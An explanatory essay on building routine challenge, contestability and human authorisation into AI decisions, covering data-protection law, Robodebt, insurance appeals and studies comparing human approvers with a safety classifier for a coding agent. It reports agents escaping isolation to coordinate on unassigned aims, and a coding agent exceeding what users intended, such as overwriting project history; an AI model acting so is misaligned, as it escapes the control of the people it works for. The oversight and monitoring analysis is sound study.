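# Making challenge and human permission routine in AI decisions

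## What does it mean for challenge and permission to be the default?

Public agencies, companies and private individuals now use AI systems to recommend decisions, make them and carry out the work that follows. A system may score a loan application, refuse a welfare payment or rewrite a company's software. People used to handle much of this work, and their jobs gave them the chance to ask why, object or refuse to sign, though they often did so badly or not at all. When software does the work, that chance disappears unless someone builds it into the process.

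Challenge and permission can take the form of three checks. Questioning means that someone demands the reasons for a decision. Organised counter-argument gives a person or a system the job of arguing against a proposal before anyone adopts it. Authorisation means that a named human must give permission before an action or release goes ahead. All three are old, and most institutions use them for some decisions. Making them routine is harder, because they must happen whenever an AI system decides or acts, even when nobody has the energy to insist on them.

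The matter is pressing in late 2026 because large numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser, are now at work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported this year that the share of GitHub code projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Developers' methods for aligning agents (getting them to pursue the goals people intend) and for monitoring them remain imperfect. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, opens with an incident from July in which agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, coordinated, and took up aims outside their assigned tasks. Törnberg argues that people should keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and that agents can choose their own means within those limits without a human approving every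 step.

### What each check can do

"Challenge" means any demand that someone explain, defend or reconsider a decision. Its simplest form is questioning, which draws out the reasons for the decision. A refused applicant who learns which facts counted against her can check whether they are true. But an agency can explain a decision fully without changing it, so affected people also need contestability, which is the ability to dispute a decision and get it changed if it is wrong.

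*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines a decision as contestable when the person has enough information to demand that the authority revoke it. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which is about doing better next time. If a lender tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan, she knows what to aim for next year, but not whether the lender recorded this year's income correctly.

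Counter-argument supplies the missing case against a proposal. Questioning mostly tests the reasons the proposer chose to give, and those can be good even when the proposal omits evidence that would defeat it. Some of that evidence is lost without anyone hiding it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analysis that favours one option with moderate confidence, provided demand holds up and a certain supplier stays available. After competent people and competent software have summarised the analysis a few times, the executive reads that the option is optimal. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". Someone whose job is to oppose the proposal has a reason to go back and find the conditions.

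Neither of these checks can stop an agency from acting. It can hear a strong objection and cut the payment anyway, or cut it before the objection arrives. Authorisation is the only one of the three that makes the action depend on human approval. It also depends on the other two, because an approver who has seen no reasons and heard no opposing case has little to judge with. Hill therefore treats authorisation as more than a signature, requiring that the approver have access to the relevant uncertainty and a real chance to alter, limit or refuse the action.

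### Silence as yes, silence as no

A default is what happens if nobody does anything. Under American drug law, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not act on a company's applications, the company can start testing a new drug on people but cannot sell it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application to test a drug takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a hold. FindLaw's copy of the regulation still had this wording in January 2025. The U.S. Code's section on *New drugs* forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market unless an approval is in effect.

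The default determines who has to make the effort. If an act goes ahead unless someone stops it, the objector must notice it, find grounds and object in time. The FDA, answering comments on its rules for holds, described a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide". If an act waits until someone approves it, the proposer has to persuade the reviewer, and a distracted reviewer delays the act instead of letting it through.

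Engineers made the same distinction for machines long before today's agents. At level 5 of an automation scale on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the recommendation before the computer acts. Even with the same computer, recommendation and person, silence prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

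Two defaults shifted in 2026 towards letting AI systems go ahead. In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force on 5 February. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition on fully automated significant decisions, with narrow exceptions, to a permissive regime with safeguards. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive personal data. For most other decisions, an organisation may let the system decide if it informs the affected person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

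The other change concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent used to ask for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, and that users grew tired and stopped reading what they approved. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, dates the switch to fewer prompts to 14 August, with security checks still running. Anthropic confirmed the new setting in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users had already shifted towards automatic approval, though they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

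Waiting for approval can itself do harm, so the default should be chosen separately for each kind of act by asking which mistake would be harder to undo. A benefits agency protects claimants if it requires approval for every cut, but requiring approval for every award leaves people without rent money while they wait. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related point about appeals, arguing that agencies should publish short deadlines and that their silence should not count as a denial.

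### One benefits system, three levels

The checks apply at three levels: a decision about one person, a single action by an AI agent, and the release or internal use of a model. In an invented example, a national benefits agency runs an AI system that compares 300,000 claims a month with payroll records and selects 6,000 for a benefit cut. One belongs to a cleaner whose employer paid her March wages late. She received two pay packets in April, and the system treated her income as having doubled.

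If cuts go ahead unless someone stops them, her payment falls and she receives a letter with a deadline for disputing it. She has to work out that the pay date caused the problem. Huang and Grote likewise place the burden on the person subject to the decision, who must detect the error in order to contest it. If 600 of the 6,000 cuts are wrong and one in five wronged claimants disputes the cut and wins, 120 people get their money back and 480 do not.

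If cuts wait until a caseworker approves them, the burden falls on the agency instead. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 6,000 cuts takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. At one minute a case, a single employee could review them all, but would very likely be rubber-stamping them, or approving them without forming an independent judgement. If seven careful caseworkers catch half the errors, they prevent 300 wrong cuts a month. These rates are made up, and different rates could reverse the comparison, which is why measurements of how well human approval works matter so much.

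Now suppose that the agency turns the system into an agent that can send letters, suspend payments, open a debt file and order an employer to deduct money from wages. Each of these acts is separate from the conclusion that the cleaner earned too much. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that software should settle permission at the moment the agent calls a tool, rather than rely on one broad grant of trust at the start. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, to stay within what that human delegated, and to remain open to dispute afterwards. If deductions go ahead by default, the order reaches the cleaner's employer at two in the morning, and a supervisor can stop it only if they happen to be watching. If deductions wait for permission by default, the order stays in a queue until a named officer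 releases it.

The third level is the system as a whole. When the supplier offers a new version, the agency must decide whether to rely on it. By default, the version could either go live on the first of the month unless an official objects, or stay out of use until an official who has seen the test results approves it. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) argues for requiring approval in safety-critical settings. It proposes that an AI system's recommendations count only as proposals, that final approval come from a level of responsibility the organisation has named in advance, and that unresolved disagreement stay on the record. The supplier faces the same kind of decision before it sells the version, and an earlier one when it first uses the model on its own code and research, where no customer can see it.

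A flaw missed at this level recurs in every similar case. If the new version misreads late wages, it does so for every worker whose employer pays late, but the appeals arrive one at a time and each looks like an isolated mistake. No claimant can be expected to prove that the model is unreliable. Huang and Grote assign that burden to developers and decision-making authorities, because judging a model's overall record takes statistical expertise and data that ordinary people lack. The official who signs off on the release knows nothing about the cleaner's case, so each level needs its own check, though not necessarily a human at every transaction. Hill points out that an executive may have exercised authority earlier, by approving the thresholds and permissions under which an automated system runs, in which case that policy and its exceptions are what need to be governed.

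### Before the act and after it

A check before a decision takes effect can prevent harm that a later remedy can't repair. The cleaner who wins her appeal in July receives the missing money, but she doesn't get back the flat she lost in May. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on the earlier check in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. The British regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), likewise counts human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer looks at the decision while it can still change, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Remedies are still worth having because they catch what the earlier check missed, and because the claimant knows things,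 such as when her employer paid her, that no caseworker would think to look up.

People can have a right to challenge decisions without challenge being routine. The legal right to contest an automated decision, for example, has an effect only if someone uses it, and that depends on the person's knowledge, time and nerve. A routine challenge happens whether or not anyone asks for it, as when every file of a certain kind goes to a second reader.

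Officials can also have formal powers that are hard to use in practice. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. Many worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without proper review.

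### What a check needs to be real

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing a system reduces risk only if that person can make a relevant difference, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions, and wants to do the job the role exists for. They warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work.

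To make challenge and permission the default, an organisation has to provide five conditions: information, time, competence, power to refuse, and protection for the person who refuses. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these into measures an auditor could check. For information, reviewers get a plain-language summary of the reasoning behind each decision. The benefits caseworker would also need to see the two pay dates, since "income above threshold" doesn't reveal the mistake. For time, each operator has a maximum workload per shift. For competence, the organisation sets out the skills each role needs and periodically tests how operators decide without the system's help.

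Power to refuse means that the job description explicitly includes overriding the system. The EDPS adds "stop-the-line" authority, an idea borrowed from factories, which lets an operator halt the entire system if they suspect a wider fault. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

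Protection is probably the easiest of the five conditions to forget, because no organisation chart shows whether it exists. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Its checklist therefore requires that operators can stop the line without risk of reprisal. A shortfall in any one condition can undo the rest. A caseworker who has full information, long experience and a protected right to refuse, but only forty seconds per file, will approve nearly everything.

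According to the EDPS, even a check that meets all five conditions is no substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, its design is at fault, and the organisation should keep it out of service until it has dealt with the risks. The invented benefits system gets one cut in ten wrong. Seven careful caseworkers would spare some claimants a wrongful cut, but the agency would do better to send the system back to the supplier.

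## How can a person affected by an AI decision get it changed?

In the hypothetical benefits case, the system wrongly cut the cleaner's payment because her wages arrived late, and she received a letter. To get the cut reversed, she needs notice, reasons, access to the record, a reviewer who can overturn the decision, a deadline and a remedy. The agency also has to repair the software to prevent the same error for other workers who are paid late.

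A person affected by a decision first has to know that software was involved, or she will assume that a caseworker looked at her file and disagreed with her. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations to the US government, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) ask for notice at two points. The agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object to the design before it harms anyone, and it should tell each person whose case the system helped decide. The second notice should explain how the agency reached the decision and what the person must present to contest it. For example, a cleaner who is told "Our records show two wage payments in April" can check her payslips, but if she is told only "Income above threshold", she has to prove that she is poor.

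Then she needs a record of the data the agency held about her and the version of the software that processed it. Landau and colleagues want agencies to be able to reproduce any contested decision, which requires version control and stored copies of the model's parameters. If the supplier updates the model in June, a reviewer handling her appeal in July could run her April data through the new version and find nothing wrong. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to settle in the contract whether they will be able to reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

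The person who reviews a benefit cut needs the power to reverse it, and should not be the person who made it. Both the agency and the claimant should have to meet deadlines. It also matters a good deal whether the cut takes effect before the appeal is decided. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it ends someone's payments, because a person without income can't easily wait for a later one.

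If the person wins the challenge, the remedy has to correct everything that followed from the mistake, including any debt entry or wage deduction. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* asks for remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules", and DLA Piper likewise says that repeated successful appeals should lead to repairing the system as well as correcting individual decisions.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar list into a score between 0 and 1. Its questionnaire includes protection against retaliation, independent audits, fee waivers and help in several languages. One formula uses the success rate of the group that succeeds least often, so an appeals process that works well only for people with lawyers scores poorly on it. The organisation fills in the questionnaire itself, so any mistaken view it has of its appeals process may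 carry over into the score.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Computer scientists have worked more on explanation than on any other part of this process. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, agree that contesting a decision requires an explanation, but doubt that a counterfactual one, such as "with $5,000 more income you would have got the loan", contains enough information to contest it in court. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue mathematically for a broader version of that doubt.

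Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. An applicant has characteristics *x*, and *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with those characteristics repays. Given only *x*, the correct decision is to lend when *p(x)* > τ, where τ is the lowest probability the bank will accept. The bank doesn't know *p*, so it applies a model's estimate of *p* to the data in its files, which may differ from the true *x*. It can therefore wrongly refuse an applicant because the estimate or the file is inaccurate. Even if both are accurate, the bank can still be wrong about her because *x* leaves out something important.

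The applicant might receive an explanation from LIME, a common tool that fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around her case and reports which characteristics raised or lowered her score. If it gives the seemingly absurd result that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she may well have found a real error. But that error could affect only applicants who differ slightly from her, while her own refusal is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for LIME, for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a tool that finds conditions under which the model's decision stays the same. Even if the applicant's intuition is sound, its conflict with the explanation shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like hers. Most models make some errors, so the bank can admit this and keep its decision.

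They then describe three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The general theorem is that, if the data about her are accurate, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This seems a better reason to review her case than to grant the loan, because the bank's model gave the majority answer and the calculation doesn't show that the majority is wrong.

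A decision based on wrong input values is more straightforward to challenge. If the applicant proves that her file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, and the bank's own model approves her application once a clerk removes it, the bank can't keep refusing her without distrusting its model. To find out whether a correction would change the result, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of inputs that she chooses.

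The last kind is overlooked evidence. A student whom software accuses of cheating may have drafts and a version history the software never considered. The accusation may have been reasonable given the original data but unreasonable once someone reads the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions from more information make no more errors on average than the best possible from less. In practice, no model takes drafts as an input, so a person has to judge how much weight to give them.

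The cleaner's case shows why an agency needs to accept more than one kind of challenge. If the field in her file is labelled "earned in April", the value is wrong and she can have it corrected. If it is labelled "received in April", the value is right, and her March payslip is overlooked evidence. An agency that only lets claimants correct their data would turn her away in the second case, even though only the field's label is different.

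All of this costs money, because the bank would have to train extra models, let outsiders probe the one it uses and answer whatever applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker can't support a challenge, automating the decision at all may be questionable. They also assume that both sides want the right answer. That is plausible for a bank that profits when borrowers repay, but less so for an organisation that saves money on each mistaken refusal, a case they leave open.

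### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", the article may not apply if the organisation adds a human to the process.

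The EU's Court of Justice narrowed one such loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused, and it argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no claim to an explanation from the agency, and the bank responsible for the decision would be unable to give one.

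*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to the information. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company could therefore comply by giving this kind of counterfactual explanation and still leave the customer with no grounds for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support more, including what-if access and information about disagreement between models. Their reading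 is reasonable but goes well beyond what the court required.

The leading case on whether human involvement is real concerns Uber drivers (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. It told the court that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it could not show that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first block to hear their side before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and its appeal to trade secrets. The drivers won but did not get their explanation straight away. Their union, ADCU, reported in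 *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that a lower court later found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in two drivers' cases.

In the more recent Uber decision, from August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human was involved in the deactivations. The fine therefore does little to clarify how much human involvement is enough. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to 2018–2022 and reports that Uber has since stopped it and has appealed. The drivers first complained in 2020. PPC Land also cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had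 a right to human intervention.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed the member states' draft in the Council, which appeared to drop the rewrite. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described the three-way negotiations between the EU institutions as yet to come, so the existing text still applies.

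Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. If an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system, the affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions that a human made with a machine's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not, but it doesn't entitle the person to a reversal. It will have little effect at first because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

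Since February, Britain's 2025 data act has allowed most fully automated decisions, provided there are safeguards. The act counts a decision as solely automated when it has no *meaningful* human involvement, so a token signature shouldn't remove a person's right to contest it. How much involvement is meaningful must still be argued case by case, much as in Amsterdam.

Colorado replaced its AI law on 14 May, before the old law ever applied, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirms that the new act, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as work, housing, credit or public benefits, so people keep their rights under the act even if a human is involved in the decision. An organisation must explain an adverse decision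 in plain language within 30 days, and the person affected can correct wrong data and request meaningful human review, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). That person cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most offenders get 60 days to fix a violation. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account.

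The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Businesses find this too vague to plan around. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for an estimate of compliance costs. An applicant whose refusal is badly handled in January will have a right that depends on an attorney general who has said enforcement will be limited at first.

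### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an appeals system can correct individual errors for years without fixing their source, although the scheme used no machine learning. It only compared two databases and did a division. This account follows the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

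The welfare department compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the year. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply proof, the software spread the tax figure evenly across the period. A student might earn A$26,000 between January and June, then lose her job and claim benefits until December. The software would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she had under-reported her income and owed money back. Under Australian law, her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which an average can't establish.

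Government lawyers had warned about this in late 2014. The proposal went to Cabinet the next year without their advice, and the department began raising debts. Almost every step needed to challenge a debt then failed. Early letters asked people to confirm their income online but did not explain the averaging or give the responsible team's phone number. Some went to old addresses. The department had the power to ask employers for payslips, but it now expected recipients to find them, sometimes years later and from firms that had closed. If recipients didn't reply, the department used the average and often added a 10% fee. It could then take the money from tax refunds or pass the debt to collectors.

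People who appealed far enough could win. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed its practice. Since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients had no way of knowing about them. The department found it harder to limit the effect of a challenge in open court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, a second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a declaration that her debt was unlawful, which the government had by then conceded.

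The Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its recommendations included publishing tribunal decisions with wider legal significance, opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and setting up a body to audit such systems. Publishing the tribunal decisions looks cheapest and might have ended the scheme in 2017.

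### The denials that nobody appeals

Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, provides rare data on how often people appeal when they can. Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment, and some use predictive software to help decide. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers denied about 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. The figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, so they cover the appeals process as a whole, not appeals against AI decisions specifically.

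The arithmetic is simple up to a point. Of 4.1 million denials, about 471,500 led to an appeal and about 380,500 of those ended in a reversal. That leaves some 3.63 million that nobody appealed. How many of those were wrong depends on an error rate that nobody has measured for 2024:

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 181,000 |
| 13% | 472,000 |
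| 40% | 1.45 million |
| 80.7% | 2.93 million |

The last row depends on the people who appealed being a random sample of everyone refused, which they almost certainly were not. Patients are more likely to appeal when the mistake is obvious, the treatment is expensive or the doctor's office is willing to do the paperwork, and each of these should raise the success rate. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal supplied a missing document, in which case the denial was arguably right given the information the insurer had at the time.

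Some people who don't appeal may have cases as strong as the ones that insurers reverse. Some patients are too ill to appeal, and others pay for the treatment themselves. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, because they can't pay a lawyer or take time off work.

Some evidence supports the 13% row. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a random sample of denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers from one week in June 2019. Of the denied requests for prior approval, 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. The figure is only a rough guide, because the sample included denials that patients later appealed and practice may have changed since. It is still a much better guide than 80.7%, because it comes from a random sample rather than from cases that patients chose to appeal.

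If more than about 10.5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, the appeals process left more wrong denials standing than it reversed.

### Who should look again, and at which cases

If few people appeal, one response is to offer a process they would rather use. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) ran a conjoint experiment to find how much weight people give to different features of a review. Participants chose between hypothetical processes that differed in who did the reviewing, how the review ran and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In an accompanying survey, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity, having someone understand their situation and the likelihood of a favourable outcome. The experiment measured what people want, which may not be what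 corrects the most errors. None of the participants had lost a benefit or a job in the experiment.

People therefore want a process that is human, participatory and fast. Medicare Advantage insurers could clearly provide one, although the standard objection is that no organisation can do so for millions of decisions. At twenty minutes each, reviewing all 3.63 million unappealed denials would take about 1.2 million hours, or roughly 760 full-time reviewers across the whole industry. This would be expensive, because many of the reviewers would have to be clinicians. The objection is right for smaller and more frequent decisions. A class action in the Netherlands, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and decides who gets offered it. Humans could not review each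 of those decisions in the time a passenger is willing to wait.

Organisations can instead select doubtful cases and review them without waiting for a complaint. Medicare Advantage does this at one stage. When an insurer upholds its own denial on a first appeal, federal rules require it to send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. But the patient has to make the first appeal, and nearly nine in ten denials are never appealed.

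The benefits agency could also look for wrong cuts before they take effect. Suppose it trains several equally good models, and they disagree about 900 of the month's 6,000 cuts, including 360 of the 600 wrong ones. Checking all 900 at ten minutes each would take 150 hours, about a month's work for one full-time caseworker. If the caseworker catches half of the 360 errors, 180 people keep their money without appealing, compared with the 120 who would have won it back on appeal. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the models disagreeing more often about wrong cuts than about correct ones.

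In the cleaner's case they probably wouldn't. Every model would process the same two April payments and reach the same conclusion, so she would still have to appeal. But her appeal can also help others. Suppose late wages explain 200 of the 600 wrong cuts. If one in five of those claimants appeals and wins, 40 get their money back. If the agency instead searches the month's cuts for other workers with two pay packets in April after the first successful appeal, it can reopen all 200.

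## Does human approval catch bad AI decisions?

Searching for other late-paid workers helps only after someone has appealed against a wrong cut. To prevent wrong cuts, the benefits agency can have a caseworker approve each one. Under the invented example's assumptions, careful caseworkers would catch half the errors, but real measurements are less encouraging. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people who had to approve an AI agent's commands stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In another experiment, from October, experts who were free to make every decision themselves mostly chose the option a coin flip had assigned to their agent.

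### One dangerous command per session

Most of the commands Claude Code used to ask permission for are harmless, such as running a test, but some delete files or send data out of the company. Since the switch to auto mode in August, a classifier has done most of this checking. This second AI model reads a proposed action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Before the switch, Anthropic compared the classifier with people.

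A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

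The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
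| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that already runs the classifier would stop 943 commands instead of 937 if it added one of these testers. The catch rate would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have to read every prompt.

The testers also blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, where the company would need them most, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise. But even with independent mistakes, the testers and the classifier together would have caught only about 90.5% of the commands, so the bigger problem is how few the testers caught overall. To reach 95% together with the classifier, they would have had to stop 64 of the 116.

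Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but people who approve everything quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which may account for some of the drop. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless, so a tester who blocked 5% of dangerous commands late in a session was doing hardly better than someone who refuses a few prompts without reading them.

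Ordinary users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic observes in its account of trustworthy agents that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. A plan also comes once, in ordinary language, before the user has clicked through dozens of other things. The rejection rate shows that users read the plans, which bears on when an agent should ask for permission. They may not be catching dangerous plans, though, since a user may reject one because she wants a different colour scheme.

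According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that relies on human approval at every step may therefore have less of it than its policy suggests.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were working on a vendor's exercise and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk would presumably read more carefully. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some idea of how much a stake helps. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people difficult questions, which they could always decline to answer, and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They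 were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the advice less and declined more, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Answering a quiz isn't the same as approving a command, but these results suggest that a stake in the outcome would have raised the 13.6% without solving the problem.

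A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its results don't come from blocking everything. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

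Those nine misses suggest what a person can add. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over any classifier because she knows what she meant. The 52 cases also included actions that employees had refused at the time, so attentive people doing their own work do stop some of them. The company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

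Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result. Its agent is more useful, and can use more of the computing power Anthropic sells, if it works for hours without stopping to ask. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked parts of the classifier with synthetic cases and helped reduce its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. But Apollo didn't test people on the same cases, so the comparison between human and machine relies on Anthropic's own study.

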